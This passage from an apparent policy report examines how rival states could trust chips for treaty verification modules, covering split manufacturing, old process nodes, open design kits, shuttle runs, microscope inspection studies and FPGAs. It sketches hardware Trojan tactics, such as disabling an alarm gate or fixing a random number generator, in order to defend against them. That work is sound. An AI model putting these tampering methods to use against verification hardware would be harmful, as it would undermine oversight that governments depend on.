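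Perez and Pagliarini describe another variant, which assumes that both factories are untrusted and equally capable. It uses an unusual transistor with contacts on its top and bottom. The first factory wires up most of the circuit from one side, and the second adds a few critical connections from the other. The variant's designers tested it on ten small benchmark circuits.

None of this stops a factory from altering the die it makes. NDIA's working group considered a related approach, dividing a design among separate chips, and noted that the untrusted chips would still be vulnerable to Trojans.

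### When the factory already has the design

All these methods depend on keeping the netlist from the first factory. That is hardly possible for a verification module, because neither state would accept a chip whose design it could not examine, and a state that has the design can pass it to its own foundry. Perez and Pagliarini write that an attacker with the netlist "completely nullifies" the security of the split.

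A block of four gates is enough to show why. Suppose that the published netlist of a module contains the following:

- an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when a measured bit differs from the declared one;
- a timing gate (an AND), which outputs 1 when a check is due and the data are ready;
- an alarm gate (an AND), which takes the outputs of the XOR gate and the timing gate and reports a violation when both are 1;
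- a request gate (an AND), which handles requests for reports and has no connection to the other three.

The prover's foundry makes the lower layers and wants to disable the alarm. If every wire between the gates is above the cut, the foundry sees one XOR gate and three identical AND gates, so a random guess at which AND gate is the alarm gate is right one time in three. Seeing either of two wires would identify it. A wire from the XOR gate can only lead to the alarm gate, and if a wire joins two of the AND gates, the alarm gate is the one that receives the signal. Even with both wires hidden, the layout could help the foundry guess, because the alarm gate probably sits close to the XOR gate.

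But the foundry doesn't need to find the alarm gate. There is only one XOR gate, and a Trojan that holds its output at 0 stops the block from registering any difference. The Trojan could get past the tests by waiting for a trigger, like the one Yang and colleagues built.

A real module would have thousands of gates of each type, but also many more visible wires, because ordinary layouts keep most of their wiring in the lower layers. If the two states had also approved the layout file, the foundry could look up the gate's position.

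*Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing*, by Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, does assume an attacker who has the netlist. It proposes a standard called *k*-security for a stack of two dies, one of which holds only wires. Every gate must be indistinguishable from at least *k* − 1 others, so that an attacker who picks a target has at most a 1 in *k* chance of being right. The four-gate block scores only *k* = 1, because its XOR gate is unique. In c432, a test circuit of 160 gates, lifting every wire to the wire-only die achieved *k* = 48 but made the wiring 477 percent longer. Knechtel and colleagues say that later attacks, which matched patterns in the physical layout, have cast doubt on the guarantee.

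### Choosing the wiring or the key later

A locking key may not restore the secret, even though the second factory adds it after the first has finished. In the scheme of Sengupta and colleagues, the designers fix the key before they draw the lower layers and build the lock around it. A foundry that knows what the chip is supposed to do can search for the key that makes its locked circuit behave that way. Knechtel and colleagues describe a 2015 attack that did this by comparing the locked circuit with a working chip, which undermined every locking scheme then in existence. Later schemes resist that attack better, though researchers have found other ways to break many of them. Sengupta's team excluded such attacks on the grounds that the foundry has no working chip to compare with. Under a treaty, the foundry could simulate the published design instead, and its government would soon have finished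 modules.

Splitting production keeps more of its protective value if the wiring is still undecided when the first factory does its work. Polla mentioned gate arrays, regular grids of transistors that become a particular circuit only when the upper wiring connects them. They reveal nothing about the chip's purpose, and their regularity makes a foreign circuit easier to spot, but the finished chip is significantly worse than a custom design. Two states could publish the netlist, wait for the wafers, and then draw lots to decide which part of the grid will do which job, so the foundry could not have known which transistors would end up in the alarm gate. An FPGA delays the decision even longer, because its user loads the logic after manufacture.

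The draw would protect against a targeted Trojan but not against a general weakening of the transistors that makes chips fail early. Memory and the noise source of a random number generator need distinctive layouts, so the first factory would still recognise them. The secret would also last for only one batch, because the first factory's government can read the wiring once it has a finished chip. The next batch would then need a new draw and new upper masks. The scheme also works only if the second factory wires the chip as the draw requires.

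### One half for each rival

In IARPA's version of split manufacturing, the second factory is trusted. Two rival states have no factory that both trust, so an obvious compromise is for one to make the transistors and the other the wiring. Patnaik and colleagues point out that split manufacturing is secure only if the two factories do not collude. Rivals are probably less likely to collude than any two companies, but this protects them little, because each already has the full design and can do damage alone.

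The state that makes the transistors could use the dopant-level Trojan described by Becker and colleagues, which needs no change to the wiring. The state that makes the wiring cannot add transistors, but it can cut or reroute connections. For example, it could make the module's keys predictable by tying part of a random number generator to a fixed voltage.

The handover gives the second state a useful chance to inspect the wafers. It can image a sample before adding its own metal layers. It can also finish a few wafers with wiring designed only for testing, a method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed for catching Trojans from the first factory. The first state can check the wiring later if it receives finished chips chosen at random, and the upper layers are easier to examine because their wires are wide. The second state takes the larger risk because altered dopants, which would come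 from the first factory, are the hardest changes to find.

Splitting the work also lowers the yield. If 90 percent of chips survive the first state's steps, 90 percent survive the second's and 90 percent survive the join between them, only 73 percent work. When a chip fails, the cause may be a bad transistor, a bad wire, poor alignment or damage in transit. Electrical tests at the handover would settle some disputes over who is at fault, but not those over chips that pass every test and fail a year later. A state that wanted to delay the agreement could lower its quality slightly, and its rival would find it hard to tell this from the ordinary problems of a new process.

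## Older manufacturing processes that every party can run and inspect

Two rivals could choose a manufacturing process old enough for each to run alone, instead of dividing one chip between their factories. More states have older processes, so neither side would depend on the few factories that make the newest chips. Older processes also make larger transistors and wires, which gives an inspector with an electron microscope a better chance of noticing a change. Easier inspection matters more for a treaty, because the side that did not make the chip still has to check it.

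### Which countries can make what

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) counted only five nations with top-end foundries. Many more can make chips with older processes. The table gives examples of factories in each territory, whoever owns them.

| Territory | 180 and 130 nm | 90 and 65 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SkyWater, GlobalFoundries | SkyWater | Samsung (Texas) |
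| China | SMIC, Hua Hong | SMIC, Hua Hong | SMIC |
| Russia | Mikron | Mikron at 90 nm; 65 nm developed but not in volume production | None |
| European Union | X-FAB | STMicroelectronics | STMicroelectronics, GlobalFoundries |
| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | GlobalFoundries | GlobalFoundries | UMC |
| India | A government laboratory at 180 nm | None | Planned |

None of these territories makes all the equipment its factories use. Lithography machines, which project the mask patterns onto the wafer, come mainly from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan. American companies supply much of the equipment for etching, depositing layers and measuring the results. A 28 nm process normally needs immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer, and ASML and Nikon have been the only established suppliers. China is trying to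 replace them. In 2024 its industry ministry listed a Chinese lithography machine with a resolution of 65 nm, well short of an immersion machine's. Russia is much further behind. Mikron licensed its 180 and 90 nm processes from STMicroelectronics, and sanctions now restrict its access to Western equipment and parts.

Dependence on toolmakers is probably more of a supply problem than a trust problem. A toolmaker can withhold spare parts, but to plant a Trojan it would have to know which wafers carried the module and change a pattern set by someone else's masks.

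The United States and China can both make chips at 28 nm, so they would choose an older process only to make inspection easier. If Russia also had to make the chip, the parties would be limited to about 90 nm. Even at the same node, their chips would not be identical, because each foundry has its own design rules and standard-cell library. Engineers would have to redraw a layout made for SkyWater's 130 nm process before SMIC could use it.

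### What inspectors found at each node

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium, tested how well inspectors can compare a chip with its layout file. The study used four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, with 3.4 million standard cells in total. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so Moos, who had designed them, made small changes to the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. A separate group had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

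The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layers, then took several thousand images with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the images together, aligned them with the layout and cropped out an image of each cell. It checked for added cells by looking for vias where the layout showed only filler, which has no function. It checked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of its supposed type.

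Each chip had ten changes: four added cells and six replacements. The team found every added cell, with no false alarms at 90 and 65 nm, 4 at 40 nm and 17 at 28 nm. Replacements were harder to find. The table gives the original results beside those of Dorschel and colleagues, who reanalysed the same images in 2026 by comparing via positions.

| Node | Cells in chip | Replacements missed, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replacements missed, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
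|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 0 of 6 | 136 | 0 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 0 of 6 | 6 | 0 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 0 of 6 | 11 | 0 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 0 of 6 | 91 |

In the 2023 results, the 28 nm chip was clearly harder to inspect than the others, but inspection did not get steadily easier on older processes. The 90 nm chip produced far more false alarms than the 65 or 40 nm chips. The 65 nm result in 2026 was bad because the new software misclassified bright spots in the images as vias. Each chip also had only six replacements, so an inspector who finds all six could still have a true detection rate as low as 61 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

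Older chips don't save microscope time either. Imaging took between 23 and 53 hours per chip. It took about 75 hours per million cells at 90 nm and 25 hours at 28 nm, because the larger cells on older chips cover more silicon.

Dorschel and colleagues found that part of the difficulty at 28 nm lies in the cells themselves, so a better microscope may not solve the problem. They scored the similarity of every pair of cells of the same width but with different functions, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three older nodes and 0.5 at 28 nm, where five pairs scored 1. Two governments could easily afford a better microscope, which Steffen Becker, one of the 2023 team, told COMPAMED, a medical-technology trade fair, would be a multi-million-dollar investment.

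Choosing an old node is not enough to ensure that inspection catches swapped cells. The random replacements tested in 2023 mostly didn't involve lookalike cells, which a competent attacker would choose. The 90 nm library contains one such pair, an XOR gate and its inverse, and the 90 nm chip used those two cells about 8,300 times. At 65 nm no pair had a similarity score of exactly 1, but the new method still missed about half of the simulated swaps for two of the ten most similar pairs.

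Designers can remedy this by leaving the lookalike cells out of the design. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. When Dorschel and colleagues banned nine types of cell from a small processor at 28 nm, area increased by 0.013 percent, power increased by 0.022 percent, and timing worsened by 0.047 percent. This ban makes 28 nm a more reasonable choice than the 2023 results suggest, though nobody has repeated the contest with it.

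This inspection would still miss several kinds of tampering. Pictures of the lowest layers do not show changed dopants, or wires that were cut or rerouted in higher layers. The 2023 team also assumed that the layout could be trusted. Baker and colleagues list a harder task, checking a scanned chip against the original description of its logic, as an unsolved research problem.

### A nuclear inspection device built from 1970s parts

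Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the raw measurement would reveal how the warhead is built. Researchers have designed devices called information barriers, which take the measurement, keep it hidden and display only pass or fail. The host country fears that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears that it will show a pass for any object. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser said that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings can make one that "always gives you a green light".

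Earlier prototypes used FPGAs or processors such as Intel's 486, and one used Windows XP. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) argued that such complexity was one reason no design had won wide acceptance in thirty years. They built theirs around the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers.

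They argue that the 6502's age makes a backdoor unlikely. A saboteur in the 1970s could hardly have planted one for an inspection device that nobody had yet specified, and such a flaw is unlikely to have gone unnoticed since. They also cite the chip's simplicity. It has 4,237 transistors, where a modern processor has billions, and its features are 8 microns, about 60 times as large as those of a 130 nm process. Enthusiasts have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs and built a working copy from separate transistors. The processor is also so slow that hiding elaborate malicious software in it would be very hard.

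The prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two custom expansion cards, one to power a standard radiation detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate, and sorts them by energy into twelve bins. It then compares the bins with those from a reference warhead by computing

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

where *M*ᵢ is the count in bin *i* for the object and *T*ᵢ is the count for the reference. A large total means that the two differ, and the parties would negotiate the limit. In a comparison with a modern detector system, the two performed almost identically.

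Kütt and Glaser tested the device on a mock-up containing small calibration sources, not on a warhead. The age argument also doesn't cover the cards, which they designed themselves. The cards include a ready-made high-voltage module, though Kütt and Glaser say separate parts could replace it.

A verification module could be as simple as the 6502, but it could not rely much on the chip's age. Manufacturers still make the 6502, and a new one is no more trustworthy than any other new chip. Genuine old stock would be safer but slow. The processor runs at 1 MHz, and the prototype needs about 50 microseconds to record a single gamma ray. In that time, a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second between servers moves 5 million bytes.

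### How much fits on an old chip

A new design on an old process can do much more. A verification module would be built around a root of trust, a small controller that holds the device's keys and checks its software. OpenTitan is a well-known open design for one. For a rough size estimate, suppose the controller needs a million standard cells, a round number chosen for illustration. The number of cells per square millimetre at 65 and 28 nm comes from the chips of Puschner and colleagues. For 130 nm, the estimate below scales their 90 nm figure by the square of the feature size, the rule Wahby and colleagues use for area.

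The module might also have to hash everything that passes over a link, or compute a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that nobody can later substitute a different record. The 256-bit version of SHA-3, a standard hash function, takes in 136 bytes at a time and scrambles them in 24 rounds. A circuit that does one round per clock cycle therefore handles about 5.7 bytes per cycle (136/24). The table assumes 50,000 cells for each such circuit and plausible clock speeds for each process. The clock speed it assumes for 28 nm is five times the one for 130 nm. That is at the low end of the range in Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on trustworthy chip supply chains, which puts the difference in power and speed at five to ten times.

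| | 130 nm | 65 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells per mm² | 104,000 | 309,000 | 1,530,000 |
| Area of the controller | 9.6 mm² | 3.2 mm² | 0.7 mm² |
| Assumed clock speed | 200 MHz | 500 MHz | 1,000 MHz |
| Data hashed by one circuit | 1.1 GB/s | 2.8 GB/s | 5.7 GB/s |
| Circuits needed for 100 GB/s | 89 | 36 | 18 |
| Area of those circuits | 43 mm² | 5.8 mm² | 0.6 mm² |

Even at 130 nm, the controller would be smaller than the original 6502, which measures 3.9 by 4.3 mm. This estimate excludes memory, which could easily double the area. Hashing a link between servers at full speed would require a much larger chip at 130 nm, but a foundry could still make it. The circuits would have to hash packets separately and combine the results, because SHA-3 processes the blocks of a message one after another. Baker and colleagues estimate a bandwidth of one terabyte per second between accelerators.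 At that rate, the hashing circuits alone would cover about 420 mm² at 130 nm and 6 mm² at 28 nm.

Getting the data into the chip is harder than hashing it. A link of 100 gigabytes per second typically consists of eight lanes running at about 100 gigabits per second each, and a receiver built at 130 nm can handle roughly a tenth of that per lane. A newer chip would have to receive the signal and spread it over many slower lanes. That chip could drop or change packets before they reached the 130 nm chip, so the parties would have to trust it too, unless the 130 nm chip could check its output.

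### Checking a fast chip with a slow one

Wahby and colleagues designed Zebra, a system in which a trusted chip from an old factory checks the calculations of an untrusted chip from a modern one. They call the untrusted chip the prover and the trusted chip the verifier. This report uses "fast chip" and "checking chip" instead, to avoid confusing the chips with the states.

Designers must first write the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications, done modulo a large prime number. The protocol then works backwards from the answer:

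1. The fast chip does the calculation and sends the result. For each layer, there is a polynomial that encodes the output of every gate. The checking chip picks a random point on the polynomial for the final layer and works out its value there from the claimed result.
2. If the result is right, that value equals a very large sum over gates in the layer before. The checking chip doesn't add it up. It questions the fast chip about the sum one variable at a time, and fixes each variable at a random number only after the fast chip has answered.
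3. This leaves a claim about a random point in the earlier layer. The chips repeat the process until they reach the original input, which the checking chip has and can evaluate itself.

A fast chip that gives a wrong result has to keep lying to stay consistent. Its lie survives only if one of the random numbers happens to fall where the false polynomial and the true one agree. For a calculation with *d* layers of *G* gates and an output of |*y*| numbers, the chance of this is less than

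(log₂|*y*| + 5*d* log₂*G*) / *p*

where *p* is the prime and the first logarithm is rounded up. With 20 layers of 16,384 gates, an output of the same width and a prime near 2⁶¹, that is about 6 in 10¹⁶. The guarantee holds however powerful the fast chip is. The work of the checking chip grows roughly with *d* log *G* plus the size of the input and output, whereas doing the whole calculation would take *d* × *G* steps.

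Wahby and colleagues used circuit synthesis, simulation and published measurements to estimate how much energy a 350 nm checking chip and a 7 nm fast chip would use together, compared with a 350 nm chip doing all the work itself. On the number theoretic transform, an operation common in signal processing, the pair used about as much energy as the single chip at about 1,000 points, and between a half and a third as much on larger inputs. The pair also used about half as much energy on elliptic-curve multiplication, which many encryption systems use, but only with several hundred multiplications running in parallel. In the largest transform they tabulated, the checking chip's calculations took 17,000 microjoules and the fast chip's took 150.

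The gains depend on a gap of more than a decade between the two processes and on calculations with tens of thousands of operations. Even then, the pair is orders of magnitude less efficient than using the fast chip alone and trusting it. The random questions also have to be prepared in advance and kept from the fast chip until they are used. At 10,000 calculations per second, a day's supply fills a 10-terabyte drive. The 2016 comparison left out the work of preparing the questions, assuming it would be spread across thousands of checking chips. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, by Wahby, Ji and colleagues, describes a successor system called Giraffe, includes this work in the comparison, and still finds cases where the method is worthwhile.

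Hashing is not a promising case because it operates on individual bits, and these operations become very bulky when rewritten as additions and multiplications modulo a prime. AI calculations are mostly multiplication and addition, but accelerators do them in number formats that also translate badly into this form. The proof also would not show whether the fast chip at the end of the link had passed on the real traffic, since it shows only that a result follows from a given input.

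Zebra might suit rivals better for some other heavy calculation. Each state could attach its own checking chip, with its own secret challenges, and neither would have to trust the other's. But each checking chip must receive the input and output, which the party being checked may want to keep secret. The proof doesn't stop the fast chip from leaking data either. Wahby and colleagues assume that the fast chip can communicate only with the checking chip, so the two states would have to enforce that physically.

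### What an old process does not settle

Changed dopants remain a risk on an old process, although a small chip would give inspectors less area to cover with dopant-sensitive microscopy.

Old chips are also easier to attack once the module is in a data centre. Flashbots points out that dense chips are much harder to probe for secrets, or to read through their electromagnetic emissions. The prover has the module on its own premises for years and would gain a great deal from extracting the signing key. A process that helps the verifier find Trojans therefore also helps the prover extract the key, and the module would depend more on its tamper-proof enclosure. This is a reason to choose a process no older than inspection requires. For the United States and China, something between 65 and 28 nm looks more sensible than 130 nm, provided the designers leave out the lookalike cells.

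The more basic difficulty is that a state can't verify another state's chips just by being able to make its own. Suppose China and the United States both produce the module at 65 nm from the same public design. The American engineers know that their own chips are sound, but the chips in Chinese data centres may have come from a Chinese foundry. They learn the process and its normal defects by making their own chips, but they can't use those chips as a reference for the Chinese ones, because the two foundries use different cells and layouts. For that they would need the Chinese layout file and enough information about the Chinese foundry's cell library to know what each cell should look like.

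## Open design kits and shared wafer runs

The layout file and cell details that the American engineers would need from the Chinese foundry are normally secret. A foundry gives its process design kit, which includes the cell library, only to customers who sign a nondisclosure agreement. SkyWater, GlobalFoundries and the German research institute IHP have each published a kit for an old process. Two rival governments could use one of these kits to design a chip, check each other's work and show the design to anyone.

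### What a kit contains

A process design kit (PDK) holds what designers need to draw a chip for one process. According to *Integrated Circuits design using open-source EDA tools and open-source PDK's* (Herman, 2025), a kit contains drawings of the standard cells, of the input-output cells that connect the chip to its pins, and of larger blocks such as memory. It also contains models for simulating the transistors, a manual of layout rules, and files for two automatic checks. The design-rule check finds shapes that the factory can't print reliably, such as wires too close together. The layout-versus-schematic check works out which circuit the shapes form and compares it with the intended one.

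A finished layout file contains a copy of every cell the designer used, so if the design kit is confidential, the file is too. Flashbots points out that this applies even to a company that designed all the logic itself. Two governments using a confidential kit could publish the source code of a verification module but not the layout file sent to the factory.

The foundry could license the kit to both governments, and their experts could check the layout in private. But the foundry's government might forbid the license, and outside researchers would still see nothing. NW-AI Hub (2026), an American research consortium, admits only US entities to its shared 28 nm production run and bans any transfer abroad.

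### From source code to a layout both sides can compare

The alarm circuit in the earlier example consists of one XOR gate and two AND gates. In the hardware language Verilog it takes one line:

`assign violation = (measured ^ declared) & due & ready;`

The two governments first agree on this text and on exact versions of the kit and the design tools. According to OpenLane's *Using PDKs*, a separate program has to convert most open kits before they can be used. Both sides should therefore record a cryptographic fingerprint of the converted kit. The shared-run company wafer.space offers a project template that installs the tools through Nix, a system for reproducing a software setup, and takes a design from source code to layout with one command.

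That command starts LibreLane, which runs a series of open programs. Yosys turns the line of Verilog into a netlist of cells from the kit. It may well replace the two AND gates with a single three-input one. The netlist is tied to a particular technology but doesn't include the gates' positions (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023, *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*). OpenROAD then places the cells and routes the wires, and a last program copies in the cell drawings and writes the GDSII file.

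Each government does this on its own computers and compares the files. The files may differ because GDSII records the date each one was written, which is enough to change the fingerprint, and because placement software can give different results if its settings or random starting values differ. The parties can fix the dates and settings in advance. They can also overlay the two drawings and subtract one from the other, layer by layer. Somebody then has to explain any shape left over.

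If the drawings can't be made to match, one side can supply the layout and the other can verify it. The layout-versus-schematic check recovers the circuit, and equivalence checking then proves that the circuit does what the source code describes. This is a weaker test than matching the drawings, because a layout can contain the right circuit and still have odd shapes that make it unreliable.

Matching files also don't rule out a flaw in the tools. If both governments run the same sabotaged program, they get the same sabotaged layout. Running the equivalence check with unrelated software, perhaps a commercial product, would make such sabotage much harder to hide.

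### Three open kits and their owners

The technical entries in this table come mainly from Herman's comparison.

| | SkyWater 130 nm | GlobalFoundries 180 nm | IHP 130 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cells | Several libraries | Two libraries | One basic set |
| Input-output cells | Published | Published | Published |
| Memory blocks | Partial, from a generator or third parties | Published | Six sizes published |
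| Status of the kit | Alpha release | Experimental | Alpha release |
| Factory | Minnesota | Singapore | Frankfurt (Oder), Germany |
| Controlling owner | IonQ | Government of Abu Dhabi | Publicly funded institute |

Memory is a difficulty, unlike input-output cells. IHP's largest memory block holds 16 kilobytes, so a controller with 128 kilobytes of working memory would need eight. Herman lists none of the three as offering flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Herman rates the coverage of IHP's kit as excellent but calls the kit a preview.

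None of the kits contains the process recipe, which includes the doses, temperatures and etching times. A government with SkyWater's kit can therefore design a chip for SkyWater's factory, but it can't make the same chip at home or tell whether the factory followed its usual steps.

Herman also mentions a fourth kit, for a 55 nm process, which is unfinished but already has 745 standard cells. It works with iEDA, a set of open design tools from China, so the kit is probably Chinese too, and China might prefer it to an American one. So far it includes only abstracted views of the cells, which show roughly their outlines and connection points, but an inspector with a microscope needs the full drawings.

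IonQ completed its purchase of SkyWater and its factories on July 31, 2026. The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Completes Acquisition of SkyWater Technology* (2026) reports the companies' assurance that SkyWater will keep serving outside customers. According to Meador, American regulators had looked into whether IonQ might gain access to its competitors' sensitive information. Such access matters little for a module whose design is public. A bigger risk is that a new owner stops offering an old manufacturing process while an agreement is still in force.

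Mubadala still held 73 percent of GlobalFoundries after selling shares in May 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala capitalizes on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale*. The US government's stake is growing from 3 to 7 percent, Dina (2026) reported in October in *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*. China would therefore have reason to see the company's Singapore factory as partly American. By contrast, the German federal and state governments fund IHP, according to course slides from Tampere University, and its pilot line makes only prototypes and small batches.

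### How a shared run works

A mask set costs the same whether it makes ten chips or a million. In a shuttle run, an intermediary called an aggregator collects designs from many customers, places them side by side on one mask set, and splits the cost among them.

For its second run, wafer.space sold slots from March to June 2026. Customers designed their chips with the open GlobalFoundries design kit, ran the standard checks and uploaded their layouts by July 14. GlobalFoundries makes the wafers in Singapore, and contractors cut them into chips. Wafer.space promised delivery early in the fourth quarter.

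The table compares three services, using Herman's figures for ChipFoundry and IHP and wafer.space's announced prices for its third run. The last row is a calculation for a chip of about 10 mm².

| | wafer.space | ChipFoundry | IHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | GlobalFoundries 180 nm | SkyWater 130 nm | IHP 130 nm |
| Price | $5,000 for 9.95 mm², $8,000 for 20.14 mm² | $996 per mm² | €1,500 per mm² |
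| Chips delivered | 1,000, bare | 100, packaged | 20, bare |
| Quoted turnaround | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Cost per 10 mm² chip | $5 | $100 | €750 |

Shared wafer runs can take longer than quoted. For its first run, wafer.space planned to send the files to GlobalFoundries on December 5, 2025, and ship chips on March 15. Manufacturing took 12 weeks, and on April 19 wafer.space (2025) reported that it had the cut wafers but was still sorting the chips.

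The cheapest service may also offer too little chip area for a whole module. The million-cell controller estimated earlier takes 9.6 mm² at 130 nm, which scales to about 18 mm² at 180 nm. The largest wafer.space slot has 12.9 mm² for logic inside the standard ring of connection pads, enough for about 700,000 cells if none of the area is used for memory. A prototype would have to omit part of the module or split it across two chips.

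Export rules can prevent rival states from receiving a joint prototype. In 2025 Tiny Tapeout, a service that packs hundreds of small designs into one chip, told customers it could ship chips from IHP only to the European Union and Switzerland, which would have ruled out sending samples to the United States or China. It hoped for looser terms in 2026.

### What happened when Efabless closed

Until 2025 this market depended heavily on one American company, Efabless, which had run the first open shuttles on SkyWater's process. Efabless shut down abruptly in early 2025, citing "funding challenges", according to Tom's Hardware's *Efabless shuts down, fate of Tiny Tapeout chip production projects unclear*. Tiny Tapeout had one batch waiting for packaging and another still in SkyWater's factory, according to its own *Efabless shuts down*. Tiny Tapeout later resubmitted the second batch through a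 new service from Cadence, a design-software company, but the service supplies only 40 unpackaged chips per slot.

Two other replacements appeared within months. Jeff DiCorpo and Mohamed Kassem started ChipFoundry to resume the SkyWater runs. ChipFoundry (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had bought Efabless's patents and technology. Tim Ansell, who had started the free open shuttles while at Google, founded wafer.space in Singapore.

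The kit remained available after Efabless closed, so designers could take the same layouts to another service. They could hardly have done so if Efabless had owned the kit. But the new services are small businesses too. Tiny Tapeout warned that ChipFoundry would go ahead with a run only if customers filled at least half the slots, and would otherwise move those customers to the next run. Governments could pay for the empty slots so that the run goes ahead.

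### Security chips made by open and partly open routes

Most of the "open" security chips on sale have open source code but a secret layout. Flashbots puts OpenTitan, Cramium and Tropic Square in this group. Keeping the layout closed lets their designers use better processes than the open kits offer.

OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, is the best-known case. Google announced in early 2025 that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton had begun making production chips from it. Anyone can read the logic and test it for flaws, but the flash memory, analog circuits and finished layout are proprietary. A rival state could therefore study how the chip should behave but would have no layout to compare with microscope images of it.

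Andrew Huang, an American hardware engineer, created the Baochip by adding his own open processor to a 22 nm chip that another company was already paying TSMC to make. Much of the logic is public, but the analog parts, the input-output cells and some of the internal connections are not. Huang has also developed a way to photograph a chip through its back without destroying it, using infrared light, which passes through silicon. The Baochip's package leaves the back accessible for this. The pictures are too coarse to show single gates at 22 nm, but they would reveal a substituted chip or a large added block.

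A German project called HEP opened more of the design. Its researchers used open tools to take a small security chip from source code to layout, and IHP manufactured it. This is much closer to what a treaty needs, but a research chip is far from a product that must survive years in a hostile data centre.

An open layout also helps attackers, who can see where the keys are. Flashbots notes that Common Criteria, the main standard for evaluating secure chips, gives credit for keeping designs secret. Secrecy is less useful between rival states because the two governments, the most capable attackers, would have the design anyway.

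### Prototypes, practice and production

Shared runs cost so little that governments could start making prototypes before they have agreed on anything. The best use is probably joint red-teaming, in which one side plants flaws and the other looks for them. Puschner and colleagues could only simulate tampering, but two delegations could buy two full wafer.space slots for $16,000 and have an unaltered chip and one with Trojans made on the same wafers. Inspectors would have a thousand of each to take apart. The side planting flaws could also try the dopant-level Trojan of Becker and colleagues, if the altered cells passed the service's design-rule checks.

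The untampered chips would also serve as reference samples, showing inspectors what every cell looks like when printed correctly. In its second run, wafer.space sold customers uncut wafers, with everybody's designs on them, for $2,000 each. Each government could buy a slot and a wafer in its own name and check that both wafers carry the same module.

For modules that will guard real secrets, a shared run adds people whom neither side chose. The aggregator merges the customers' files and could edit one of them. There may also be more than one aggregator. In November 2025, Tiny Tapeout put 316 designs on one chip and sent it to ChipFoundry, which placed it in a shared run of its own (Tiny Tapeout's *TTSKY25b heads to ChipFoundry with 316 designs* (2025)). The governments couldn't insist on seeing the complete mask data, since other customers may keep their designs private. Some services also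 add circuits. Efabless put the customer's 10 mm² in a carrier with its own management processor (Efabless' *Chip Creation Made Simple*).

At 1,000 chips per slot, a million modules would take a thousand slots, so an agreement on that scale needs its own masks. SkyWater and IHP both warn that their open kits are not yet meant for production, although factories have made large numbers of commercial chips with the same processes. A foundry asked for a million modules might want the design redone with its confidential kit, which would make the layout secret again. The parties should get the foundry's written agreement to manufacture from the open kit before they invest in a design.

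Even then, the kit only shows what the customer ordered. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, treats trust in a design and trust that the factory followed it as separate assumptions, and calls the evidence for the second "proof of fabrication". A foundry that accepts the agreed file can still change the masks or the dopants, so inspectors have to take chips from the production run. An open kit makes their work easier because they have the exact drawing of every cell and can ban the lookalike pairs before design starts. Any laboratory in a third country could repeat the comparison if the two sides disagreed about the result.

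## Programmable chips whose logic is loaded after manufacture

A foundry that works from an open layout knows exactly which transistors will form the alarm circuit, but one that makes a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) doesn't, because the customer loads the circuit after the chip leaves the factory. Two rival states could buy ordinary FPGAs, like those already used in network equipment and aircraft, and turn them into verification modules by loading a configuration file that both have checked.

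### How an FPGA becomes a particular circuit

Most of an FPGA is a grid of identical logic cells, known as the fabric. The main part of each cell is a lookup table, a tiny memory that holds the output for every combination of inputs. The alarm circuit in the earlier example has four inputs, which makes 16 combinations, and it should output 1 for only two of them. On an FPGA, the whole circuit is one lookup table that holds a 1 for those two combinations and a 0 for the other 14.

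Each cell also has flip-flops, which hold a bit from one clock cycle to the next. Wires with programmable switches, called the routing, connect the cells. The configuration memory holds the contents of the tables and the positions of the switches, and the bitstream is the file that fills it. In most FPGAs this memory loses its contents when the power goes off, as *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) explains. The bitstream is therefore stored on a separate memory chip, and a small permanent circuit, the configuration engine, loads it at every start. The engine can also decrypt the file and check that nobody has changed it.

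### Why a Trojan is hard to aim

The security argument for FPGAs dates back to at least 2014, when a member of Cryptech, a project to build an open device for guarding cryptographic keys, suggested that a manufacturer could hardly predict what each block of the chip would do, and so wouldn't know which one to attack. Hodges (2014), in *FPGA security*, replied that FPGAs are more complex than they first appear and have backdoor problems of their own.

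Andrew Huang, who designed the Baochip, used programmable chips (FPGAs) in Precursor, a pocket-sized device with a keyboard and screen, meant for private messages and other secrets. Hackaday (2020) lists two FPGAs on its circuit board, a Xilinx Spartan-7 and a smaller one from Lattice. The Spartan-7 holds the main processor.

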